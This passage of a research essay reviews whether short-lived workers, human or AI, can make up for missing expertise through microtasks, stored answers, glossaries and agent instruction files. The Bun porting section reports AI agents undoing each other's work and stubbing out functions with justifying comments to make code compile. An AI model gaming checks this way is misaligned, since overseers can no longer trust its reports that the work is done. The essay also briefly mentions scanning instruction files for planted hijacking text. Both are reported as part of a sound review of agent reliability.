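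| Lines in first finished task | 51 | 7 |
| Correct behaviors per session, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviors per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Lines of test code per developer | 0.5 | 97 |
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Aghayi and LaToza emphasize that microtasks cut the time to a first finished task by a factor of 3.7. Much of this reduction is due to task size, since a seven-line task takes less time than a 51-line one. The time to the first line of code is a fairer comparison, and microtasks cut it by a factor of 1.3. Part of that reduction probably comes from the ready-made programming environment, because the microtask group didn't have to set up tools.

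Dividing the work this finely reduced each person's hourly output by about a quarter, though seven people still got nearly six times as much done as one. Some of the loss seems to have come from people redoing one another's work. Only 54 percent of the code that developers submitted in microtasks remained at the end of the session. If every microtask is counted as it was submitted, each developer added 2.3 correct behaviors per hour, more than those working alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference in quality wasn't significant either, though a real difference would have been hard to detect with only two programs from the microtask groups to rate.

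This result is much better than the relay's, mainly because the experimenters had already divided up the work. They wrote the descriptions that both groups used, and the microtask developers also received each function's signature, which specifies its inputs and outputs. Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure how long this preparation took. They mention an earlier industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing material for six workers, who then built the application in four weeks. The experiment also covered only new code. Aghayi and LaToza know of no system that divides up maintenance, where a developer has to understand existing code, as the 41 relay players had to.

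The developers weren't short-lived workers in the strict sense either. A microtask lasted at most 15 minutes, but each developer worked on about 32 of them and remembered the earlier ones. Before the first, they spent an average of 31 minutes, about twice the maximum length of a microtask, on tutorials and learning the unfamiliar environment. They also shared context by asking and answering questions, reading a news feed and reviewing code. They spent about 40 percent of their time on activities other than microtasks, including these exchanges, switching between tasks and taking breaks. So the experiment tests short tasks with a narrow view of the whole. It doesn't test forgetting, or missing expertise, since any competent JavaScript programmer already knew enough to write one of these functions.

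Professionals working on real products needed longer. Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2024), in *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask*, followed 17 engineers on two company projects that had no 15-minute cap. Eight were freelancers building a web application for a bus company, and nine were employees of an IT firm who added a chat bot to an existing product in time left over from other work. Writing the code for a microtask took 83 minutes on average for the bus application's screens, 31 for its internal logic and 74 for the chat bot. About 80 percent of these microtasks took less than two hours.

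The engineers produced 56 percent of the lines of code in the first project and 71 percent in the second. Reviewers rejected 16 of the freelancers' 51 submissions and none of the employees', but the employees canceled 27 of the 58 microtasks they started. Saito and colleagues had no comparison group, so their results don't show whether ordinary teams would have done better.

Two full-time staff remained on the first project and three on the second. They designed the system, wrote the specifications for the microtasks and kept the work that required knowledge of the architecture or the database. Nobody expected the microtask engineers to acquire this knowledge, and they couldn't talk to one another or attend meetings. Several didn't mind, but others complained that without an overview they couldn't suggest improvements, or that they would have written more realistic tests if they had known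 what the application was for. Each project therefore had accumulated expertise available throughout, held by a few people whose time on it was not limited.

### How far behind a newcomer starts

None of these experiments directly measures how much time a new worker needs to catch up. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, came close in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers took a handful of real issues from one of their own code repositories and recorded how long its maintainers needed to fix them. They then gave the same issues to outside contractors, experienced software professionals who had never worked on that code.

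METR has times from both maintainers and contractors for four of the issues. Maintainers fixed three of them in 5 minutes each, while contractors took 81, 69 and 93 minutes (the 69 is for a slightly different version of the issue). The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it and submitted work that still needed changes before anyone could use it. According to METR, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

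The differences in time vary less than the ratios. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the job was a 5-minute or a 20-minute one. This would fit if most of the extra time went to finding their way around the repository, which took about as long for each issue. If so, C for this repository was more than an hour, and a worker with 15 minutes would not have finished even the issue that only called for simple comments in ten files. But there were only four issues, and the contractors may also have been slower for other reasons, so these figures are at best a rough upper estimate of C.

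METR's contractors lacked two kinds of knowledge. One was local to the codebase, such as where things were and which bugs had come up before. The other was general. Contractors asked what DVC (a tool for managing data files) was, or had to remind themselves what bootstrapping meant in statistics. The AI models that METR tried on the same issues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, consistently knew the tools and techniques but seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase. Although those models are old now, the distinction between local and general knowledge matters for any remedy, because a worker can arrive with general knowledge but has to learn local knowledge on the job.

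The contractors and maintainers also graded solutions, which bears on Christiano's hope that short-lived workers could recognize good work they couldn't have produced. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to grade a solution, which fits within a 15-minute lifetime, and maintainers took 3.5. That gap was much smaller than for the repairs themselves, but the contractors' grades were far less consistent. METR gives correlations of 50 to 60 percent for contractors and 88 to 91 percent for maintainers.

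The evidence above concerns missing expertise, because the contractors were under no pressure to stop after a few minutes. METR also has some evidence on short lifetimes. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts at other tasks, which they had designed to need little background. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So even when a task needs little background, a short-lived worker can use up much of its lifetime before starting the work.

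About an hour of catching up was enough for small repairs. Aghayi and LaToza cite studies of software projects in which developers knew the project only shallowly after four months and needed up to three years to become fluent.

The gap can be wider still in the sciences. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues designed so that searching the web would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting questions they later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would get 25 percent, since each question has four options.

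Capable outsiders therefore scored nine points above chance with more than twice a worker's 15 minutes and access to most of the world's published science, while experts scored 40 points above chance. This gap measures missing expertise far more than short lifetimes, and these figures don't show how much another hour would have helped. The gap is also partly deliberate, because GPQA was designed around questions that outsiders couldn't look up, whereas ordinary scientific work includes plenty that they can. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that AI developers often use, keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so human scores on it would exaggerate the difference even more. The outsiders also had nobody to delegate to, so their 34 percent is the score of a worker acting alone rather than a tree of workers.

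## Can stored answers spare workers the learning?

It seems wasteful to make a worker learn how to handle a situation that someone else in the tree has already worked out. In his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller proposed memoization as the first step towards replacing people with software. Before showing a workspace to a worker, the software checks whether an earlier worker has seen exactly the same contents. If so, it repeats that worker's action, such as asking a sub-question, opening a pointer or replying. Otherwise, a person chooses an action, and the software stores it with the contents.

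Pointers make stored actions much more reusable. The worker who added up 7, 4 and 8 opened the list and saw the 7, so her later actions can be reused only for lists that start with 7. Ought's taxonomy gives an example that avoids this problem, in which a worker finds the length of a list. She first asks whether list #1 is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If it isn't, she asks for the rest of the list, then for the length of that, then for one more than the result, and passes on the answer without opening it. She never sees the list's contents, so the records of these two cases cover lists of any length, as long as the table also contains the smaller questions about emptiness and adding one.

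Derek Elkins built a prototype for Ought and used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After he had answered the questions that came up for two small expressions, the prototype could use his stored actions to evaluate every later expression without him, including ones that compute powers and ones that run forever.

### Two million workspaces or 400

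Suppose each worker asks two sub-questions and the tree has 20 levels below the root. The tree then has 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 workspaces. If each workspace takes one 15-minute shift and software handles 90 percent of them, people still have to work about 210,000 shifts. That is about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work for one person.

Each added level doubles the total. Automating 90 percent of the work leaves a tenth of it, which offsets only a little more than three added levels, since three doublings multiply the tree by eight and four by 16. This is why Stuhlmüller says that automating a fixed share of the actions isn't enough when the tree is exponentially large, and that the software has to take over whole subtrees.

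Memoization, or storing answers for reuse, can spare workers the learning, because when a question recurs, all the work below it recurs too. If the answer to one of the first worker's two sub-questions is in storage, 1,048,575 workspaces are no longer needed. If the whole tree contains only 400 distinct situations, people work 400 shifts, or 100 hours in total. Adding another level to the tree doubles the number of workspaces but may add no new situations.

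Stored answers would also keep workers in different branches from proving the same lemma thousands of times. Christiano proposed rerunning a branch to get a finding from it, and with stored answers the rerun would take no labor.

The figure of 400 is an assumption, and nobody knows the right number for hard intellectual work. Stuhlmüller asked whether a lookup table could cover everything the workers need to do, or whether there would be too many questions in too many fields. He thought memoization would be only a partial solution, and that software would eventually have to imitate people in situations those people had never faced.

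### Somebody has to answer first

The first worker to face a situation gets no help from the table. Elkins could fill his table with two examples because he already knew a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions, and the stored actions were that procedure written out as questions and answers. Someone who had never heard of the lambda calculus would have had to invent the procedure.

Suppose a situation comes up 5,000 times, and each worker lasts 15 minutes but needs 20 to catch up. Memoization would cut the number of workers who run out of time from 5,000 to one, but the software would then repeat that worker's failure the other 4,999 times.

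A tree could make an exception to the short lifetime for such cases. If ten of the 400 situations each require 100 hours of study, ten people could do that study once, for 1,000 hours in all, and everyone else could use the results. This may be the most useful way memoization can address the objection, but the hardest work would still depend on workers who are not short-lived.

The table would record what those ten people did, but not the hunches behind it. The exception also helps only in situations that recur, and the first attempt to invent something like Hessian-free optimization is a new situation.

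Experiments with AI agents, meaning language models that plan and carry out tasks with tools, show how much one worker's planning can help a weaker one. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) paired a large, expensive planning model, usually GPT-4o, with a small, cheap one. For each new task, the system extracts a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and looks for a stored plan with the same keyword. If it finds one, the small model adapts that plan to the task. If not, the large model writes a new plan. If the new plan succeeds, the system removes its names and numbers and stores the rest.

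| Accuracy and total cost | Small planner only | With stored plans | Large planner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers | 53.0%, $0.21 | 57.0%, $0.78 | 58.0%, $2.14 |
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 48.4%, $0.65 | 61.3%, $0.85 | 64.5%, $1.14 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 48.4%, $0.60 | 58.1%, $0.81 | 61.3%, $1.34 |
| GAIA, a set of varied research tasks | 19.4%, $3.16 | 37.0%, $16.27 | 37.6%, $69.02 |

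Across all the tests, stored plans halved the cost on average and kept 96.6 percent of the large planner's accuracy. The middle column includes tasks that the large model had to plan, so it overstates what the small model can do with a stored plan. The result is still encouraging for later workers, but it doesn't help the first one, because every stored plan came from a run that had already succeeded.

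The small model did worse with the full record of an earlier run than with the shortened plan, apparently because it couldn't handle long, unfiltered logs well. On questions about company finances, its accuracy was 72 percent with full records and 85.5 percent with shortened plans.

Context caching, also called prompt caching, stores the internal values a model computes as it reads a text, so that the same model needn't compute them again for the same text. The model still has to work out its answer, and it knows only what it would have known after reading the text without a cache. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) point out in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that such methods make each call to a model cheaper, whereas a stored answer removes the call.

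### How often the same situation comes back

Exact matches between new questions and stored ones become rare as questions carry more context. If a question comes with three background facts, each of which could take ten values, there are 1,000 possible situations. With ten such facts, there are ten billion. This is a problem for work that needs expertise, because the obvious way to help a newcomer is to put more background into the workspace. Replacing the background with a pointer that the worker doesn't open keeps the situations alike, but then the worker can't learn from it.

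Even repeated attempts at the same task diverge quickly. In *TVCACHE*, Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) stored the results of commands that agents ran while training on a fixed set of tasks. The agents made four to eight attempts at each task in every round, over five or ten rounds. The system reused a result only if the agent had reached the same state through the same earlier commands. It could reuse 14 to 25 percent of results on command-line tasks, 33 percent on database queries, and 64 percent on questions about videos, where commands seldom changed anything that later ones depended on. Training went as well as it did without reuse, so exact matching was safe, but it saved mostly time spent waiting for programs to run.

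Looser matching allows more stored plans to be reused but leads to more mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' company finance test, 46 percent of questions matched a stored plan when the keywords had to be identical. Accepting keywords that were more than 60 percent similar raised the share to 64 percent but lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 77 percent. GAIA tasks were so specific that they rarely recurred, and much of the saving came from reusing plans when an agent had to replan partway through a task.

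Small differences in wording can matter a great deal in technical work. Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, tested stored answers to questions about industrial equipment. Of 80 test questions, 48 were rewordings of questions already in storage. The system reused an answer 36 times, nine of them for questions with no counterpart in storage. In one case, the question was about the tonnage readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020. The system scored the match at 0.97 out of 1 and returned load data for one of the chillers from June.

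Merchant and colleagues conclude that no similarity threshold can fix this, because the sentences are similar but the answer depends on the few words that differ. They estimate that their system could reuse answers for only 15 to 30 percent of the full set of questions, which they hadn't selected for rewordings.

Cui and colleagues studied how to keep such errors below a chosen limit. With a similarity threshold of 0.97, a standard system reused answers for 23 percent of web searches, but in its worst test it gave more than ten times the permitted share of wrong answers. At 0.99 it reused answers for 9 percent and still gave five times the permitted share in its worst test. For a random sample of questions that have a reusable answer, their own system still asks the model and checks whether the stored answer would have been right. It stayed within the limit in all 15 tests, but with a limit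 of 1 percent it reused answers for only 7 percent of web searches.

A 1 percent error rate may be fine for a search engine, but errors accumulate across a tree of workspaces. In a tree with 20 levels below the root, a path from top to bottom passes through 21 workspaces. If 1 percent of workspaces reuse something wrongly, independently of one another, about 19 percent of these paths contain at least one error. Stuhlmüller similarly warned about automation in general that even a fairly low rate of false matches could lead to whole sequences of inappropriate actions.

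### Copied mistakes

A correct match doesn't help if the stored action is wrong. With 400 situations and two million workspaces, the software uses each stored action about 5,200 times on average, so one careless worker can affect thousands of workspaces. Without memoization, different people would have handled those workspaces, and some would probably have chosen the right action.

On the other hand, memoization makes careful checking practical. Five people could deal with each of the 400 situations independently and vote on the answer before the software stored it, which would take 500 hours in total. This should catch careless slips, but not a mistake that all five make because none of them knows the subject.

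Agents that store their own experience already have this problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent whose imperfect runs went into its memory and affected later runs. Every strategy for choosing which runs to keep did worse than it did with an error-free memory.

Deleting the faulty entry may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that draw general rules and summaries from their runs. When an agent follows a bad rule, the rule shapes its new runs, and the agent then derives the same error from those runs. Agents did better when they kept only the runs and their outcomes, and worked out new guidance for each task. Zhang and colleagues got poor results from full records, but their small model had to use the raw record directly, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. However, someone still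 has to draw lessons from the record for each task, which is part of the work that stored answers were supposed to avoid.

### Answers that go out of date

Some answers become outdated within a day of a worker giving them. The question "What is the status of work order WO-1234?" has the same wording before and after somebody closes the order, so a stored answer can be wrong even when the new question matches the old one exactly. This happens constantly in programming, where an agent may read a file, edit it and read it again. A system that matches only the command will return the old text on the second read.

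*MemTrace* (2026) gives an idea of how fast this happens. In 84 recorded runs, coding agents stored 9,226 notes tied to particular files, and for 5,261 of those notes (57 percent), a linked file later changed. Many of these notes may still have been correct, since an edit to one function needn't affect a note about another.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the safe policy of treating the state of the code as part of the situation, or discarding stored answers when the code changes. If the match covers the entire codebase, a single edit anywhere makes every stored answer unusable. Discarding answers file by file is less drastic, but *EA-Graph* (2026) found that it still flagged most of the program behaviors that an agent had already verified. A finer method has to track which values and pieces of logic each conclusion depends on, and sometimes it can't determine whether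 a conclusion still holds because the agent hasn't received the changed code.

Looser matching makes it harder to expire outdated answers. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" are almost identical as text, and *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) notes that ordinary retrieval systems keep both versions without indicating which is current.

A decomposition tree has an advantage here because it records which answers each workspace used. Ought's taxonomy proposes marking a workspace as stale when something it relied on changes, and passing the mark on through the tree as answers change, so that only the affected parts need new work. But each stale workspace goes to a new worker, who has to understand the current code, and METR's contractors seem to have needed about an hour to do that.

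## Can shared notes and glossaries stand in for hours of study?

The proposal is to give short-lived workers a shared glossary that every worker in the tree can consult, add to and correct. Explanatory notes might give them more of what people learn over months on a project than stored answers would, because a stored answer helps only when the same situation comes back. For example, a note that explains how a program handles dates can help with a bug nobody has seen before.

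For a software project, the glossary would define the names its programmers have made up, record conventions such as whether the code stores times in seconds or milliseconds, and list what each part of the code does. It would also include the next tasks and any fixes that people have tried without success, since a worker who doesn't know about yesterday's failure may well repeat it. METR's contractors had to work without most of this information.

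Nobody with a 15-minute lifetime can read the whole glossary, so workers have to look things up. With Stuhlmüller's pointers, a worker would open an index and then only the entries she needs. Some coding agents already do something similar. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, describes several that load a folder's own instructions only when the agent opens a file in that folder. One agent, Hermes, also scans each instruction file for text planted to hijack the agent, and rejects the whole file if it finds any. This is a sensible precaution because a bad entry in a shared document can mislead every worker who opens it.

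### Looking up a word

Suppose a worker gets the question "Is 221 trennic?" She has never seen the word, and the glossary has these entries:

- A trennic number is a velk multiplied by a dorrow.
- A velk is a morn that is still a morn when you reverse its digits.
- A dorrow is a morn that is one more than a sull.
- A morn is a whole number above 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself.
- A sull is a whole number multiplied by itself.

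She works out that 221 is 13 × 17, and asks one worker whether 13 is a velk and another whether 17 is a dorrow. The first worker looks up "velk" and "morn" and finds that 13 and 31 are both morns. The second looks up "dorrow", "morn" and "sull" and finds that 17 is a morn and is one more than 4 × 4. Both answers are yes, so 221 is trennic. The task takes six look-ups in a five-entry glossary because both workers have to look up "morn".

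An editor might notice that morns are prime numbers and sulls are squares. She could then rewrite the intermediate definitions, so that a velk is a prime that is still prime when you reverse its digits, and a dorrow is a prime that is one more than a square. Workers who know what primes and squares are would then need only three look-ups.

Such rewriting saves far more time when definitions are nested more deeply. If every definition contains three unfamiliar terms, and the nesting goes three levels below the word in the question, a worker has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 definitions to look up. At 20 seconds each, that takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds of a 15-minute lifetime. A fourth level brings the total to 121 definitions and just over 40 minutes. If an editor rewrites the definitions of the three terms in the top definition using familiar words, the worker needs only four look-ups, which take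 80 seconds.

Real glossaries are rarely as bad as this, because the same terms keep turning up and a worker needs to look up each one only once. But the editor's shortcut works only if familiar words exist, and Yudkowsky thought there were none for Hessian-free optimization.

### Notes for the next person

The players in Ought's relay had only a shared document for notes, but they developed some habits that would also suit a glossary. Early on, they began marking entries with square brackets and crossing things out so newcomers could see what to read and what to skip. Explicit next steps were especially useful. On one puzzle about prime numbers in geometric sequences, the notes became so messy that players spent some later turns cleaning them up and writing out what to do next.

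A reader of Ought's report suggested giving every Nth player the sole job of organizing the notes, so that the following players could catch up faster. The reader worried that players would otherwise start by trying to write code, get frustrated, and turn to the notes only after losing much of their time. One of the players replied that people had thought of the same strategy during the relay and written it down in at least one of the documents.

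Ought didn't test the idea, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose each worker has ten minutes and needs eight of them to catch up. Five workers then do ten minutes of new work between them. If one of the five edits the notes instead, and this cuts the catch-up time to five minutes, the other four do 20 minutes of new work. The editor only has to save each of them 30 seconds to break even.

The editor also has a ten-minute lifetime. If she takes eight minutes to understand the notes, she has two left to improve them, which is the problem Alexander's alchemists had with their editors. She can avoid some of it by working on one page at a time, since she can cross out a duplicate or label a failed attempt without understanding the whole puzzle. But she usually needs to understand the whole puzzle to decide on the next step.

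### Passing on an explanation

Notes can record only what worked, or they can also try to explain why. Maxime Derex and his colleagues compared the two in an experiment with French university students. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the last two settings the previous person had tried and the resulting speeds. A session lasted around 20 minutes, so the students had little more time than Ought's imagined workers.

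The average speed rose from 124 meters per hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, and the highest possible speed was about 154. The students' understanding of the wheel did not improve. On a ten-question test about which of two wheels would be faster, the first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

In another 14 chains, each person could also leave the next one a theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels got faster at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its center of mass is at the start. Of the 56 people who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, 32 received one that covered just one, and 18 received nothing relevant. People with a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They scored better than people with no theory on questions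 about that factor, but worse on questions about the other.

The theories narrowed what later people learned but didn't slow the wheels down. Derex and his colleagues expect such theories to do more harm in problems with many factors, because knowing more about one factor is unlikely to make up for knowing less about all the others. This seems plausible, but it can't be tested with this experiment because the wheel had only two factors.

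In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, points out that the students avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed, which suggests they weren't working blindly. They also learned within about half a minute how good a setting was, which is rarely possible in research.

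The experiment suggests that a glossary should keep the raw results next to any theory about them, so that later workers might notice what the theory leaves out. It also gives some hope that short-lived workers could improve a design none of them understands, though Yudkowsky's objection to the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" would still apply.

### Instruction files for coding agents

AI agents resemble short-lived workers more closely than students do, because they normally start each session with no memory of the last. Programmers therefore leave instructions for them in the repository, often in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent receives along with its task. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have such a file, which typically describes the code's layout, the tools to use and the style to follow.

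Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects, with and without a file that a model wrote using the agent's recommended command. They added 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written files. For these tasks, they compared no file, a model's file and the developers' file. The developers' files averaged 641 words.

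The models' files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the popular projects and 2 percent on the others, and raised costs by 20 and 23 percent respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent and costs by up to 19 percent. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the success rate was significantly higher with the developers' files than with the models'.

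The agents did follow the instructions. When an instruction file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the code's layout didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, wasted steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although it already had the text.

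An agent can search thousands of files for a keyword in seconds, so it may have little use for a map that would save a human contractor half an hour. Gloaguen and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have already known too much about Python for the notes to add much. They recommend writing down only what isn't already clear from the repository, such as an unusual convention.

How the notes reach the agent may also matter. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compares loading the full file at the start with giving the agent a hint that it can retrieve pages of notes when it needs them. Khatri mentions other work from 2026 in which instruction files made agents more efficient, but says that work didn't control for how the notes were delivered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists both Khatri's study and the one by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting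 results.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

The results are better when agents write notes about their own attempts. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models answer a series of questions while keeping notes. For each question, the model also decides what to add, correct or delete in the notes, without ever being told whether its answers were right. This requires at least one more call to the model per question.

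The largest gain was in the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10 percent of these puzzles with a simple prompt, 19 percent with the fuller instructions but no notes, and 99 percent with notes. Early in the series it had written a short program that tries every combination, which it stored and reused on later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12 to 14 percent, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never settled on a general method.

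Notes, like stored answers, help only if somebody first finds something worth writing down. They raised Claude's score on a 30-question mathematics exam from 23 to 50 percent, and its score on GPQA Diamond, the set of expert science questions, by about nine points. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini benefited little. They solved so few of the hard problems that their notes filled up with flawed or incomplete methods, which they were bad at correcting.

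An agent can also ruin its notes by rewriting them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used the Dynamic Cheatsheet method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, and rewrote all its notes at each step. By step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved without notes.

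They call this "context collapse". They also describe a more gradual loss, in which repeated revision favors short, general advice over the details a specialist would need. In one case they cite, the instructions for writing software tests kept turning into near-identical requests to check that methods "behave as expected".

Their own system, ACE, keeps its notes as separate items and changes only a few at a time. Each item has a record of how often it has helped or misled. One copy of the model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new items. Ordinary software then merges these into the list and removes duplicates. This division of labor resembles the proposal for dedicated editors in the relay. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that using a separate copy to draw the lessons contributed substantially to the gains.

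On average, ACE did 10.6 percent better than strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6 percent better on financial ones, and it cut adaptation time by 86.9 percent. It also worked without access to correct answers, using feedback from the environment such as the results of running its code.

These gains are much larger than any in the AGENTS.md tests. One likely reason is that ACE's notes record what went wrong in earlier attempts, which an agent can't discover by searching the files. The tasks within each of ACE's tests are also more alike than repairs to a dozen different codebases, so a lesson from one task is more likely to apply to the next.

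*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) claims even better results for a system that also revises its methods of note-taking. The system's notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Performance still drops when a weaker model uses notes made with a stronger one, but by 4 to 7 percent less than with earlier methods. Performance may also drop when a novice works from an expert's notes.

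### Porting Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used shared written rules to coordinate up to 64 AI agents at a time as they translated Bun, a popular tool he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing Bun to crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, using about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used.

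Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the patterns in Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. A table called LIFETIMES.tsv dealt with memory. In Zig, programmers decide by hand when to free each piece of memory, while Rust's compiler must be able to work out how long each reference stays valid, which is called its lifetime. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed entries for the complicated ones. Two more agents reviewed each proposal. Others then looked for contradictions between the guide and the table, and Sumner read both himself.

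For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before running it on all of them. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he had Claude add a rule against those commands.

Later, when he asked agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within a few hours. Agents did not have to remember the new rule from earlier work, because it applied to every agent that started after he added it.

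The rules alone didn't produce a working program. When the agents had translated all the files, nothing ran, and they had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then work through failing tests. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the test suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks. By the end, the entire suite passed on every platform, and Sumner reports that no tests were missing or skipped.

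He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The agents read about 78 billion tokens, most of them repeats from a cache, and wrote 690 million, which is more than 110 tokens read for each one written.

Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, a product that runs on Bun. This independently supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in use, though it can't confirm how he made it.

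Sumner knows of 19 bugs that the port introduced, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, that also contained an update Bun's development server needed. Zig runs the code inside Bun's assertions in every version of the program, but the type of assertion the agents used in Rust is left out of released versions, so the update no longer happened in those versions.

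Much of the accumulated expertise came from Sumner. He had worked on Bun since 2021 and had started it by translating part of another program line by line. He decided that the agents should translate everything at once and keep the original structure. For most of the 11 days he monitored their output, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the workflow that had caused it. He also compared much of the old and new code side by side. His role resembled that of the full-time staff in Saito and colleagues' microtask projects.

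The task also suited written rules unusually well. The old program determined what each new file had to do, so the agents didn't have to invent a design, and they already knew both languages. The documents mainly gave them local knowledge, the kind that METR's contractors had lacked.

### The limits of notes

Workers can use notes only if they have time to read them. A person reading 250 words a minute would need less than three minutes for the average developer-written file in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, counting a token as three-quarters of a word. The AppWorld notes would have taken about 55 minutes to read before they collapsed, and 86,000 tokens would take more than four hours.

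AI models read much faster than people, so an AI worker could use notes far too long for a person with 15 minutes. But one reason for dividing work into small steps was to let people check them. If a step depends on 86,000 tokens of notes, the person checking it may need to read for four hours.

Somebody also has to keep the notes up to date, since they can go stale just as stored answers can. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as configuration files. One of its author's own failures was a guide to a library of agent skills that contained three inconsistent counts. A newcomer can't tell which count is right. A partial remedy is to store a fingerprint of the source with each note, so that software can detect when the source has changed.

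Even a short and accurate note may not be enough. The workers who found that 221 is trennic could use the same definitions to test 222 or 223. But if someone asked them how common trennic numbers are among numbers with a hundred digits, there would be far too many to test one by one, and the five definitions don't include another method. An editor could add a theorem about how primes thin out among large numbers, but a worker would still have to see that it was relevant and work out how to apply it to primes that must stay prime when their digits are reversed. People usually learn to do that by first solving many easier problems about primes.

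## Can background notes be optimised against data that no worker could read?

Writing good notes on a subject requires understanding it, and some datasets are too large for anyone to study. In 2020 Christiano proposed having a computer search for the notes instead, by trying many candidate texts and keeping the one that best helps people predict the data. He called this learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalization.

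### Replacing study with a search

Suppose a planner has several years of old forecasting questions with known outcomes and wants forecasts for new questions about the coming years. The old set, D, consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y is its answer. The new set, D*, contains only questions.

The usual method is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D*. Christiano worried that the network might fit the past in a way that no sensible person would expect to hold in the future. A prior is the set of expectations a person or learning method starts with before any data, and it determines the choice between explanations that fit the data equally well. A network's prior depends on details of how it is trained, and Christiano wanted to use a person's prior instead.

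If D and D* are both small, someone can study D and then answer the questions in D* without any machine learning. If D is small but D* is too large for people to answer in full, people who have studied D answer a random sample of D*, and a model trained to imitate their answers does the rest. The model doesn't have to reason from the past to the future, because people have already done that.

In the hard case, D has billions of examples and each person has time for a few pages. Christiano would give everyone the same few pages, the background document Z, and ask them to take it as given. Z might contain some methods for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions and estimates of various quantities, such as that each person with a certain disease infects between two and three others. The search looks for the Z that makes this total as high as possible:

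log Prior(Z) + the sum, over every pair (x, y) in D, of log f(y | x, Z)

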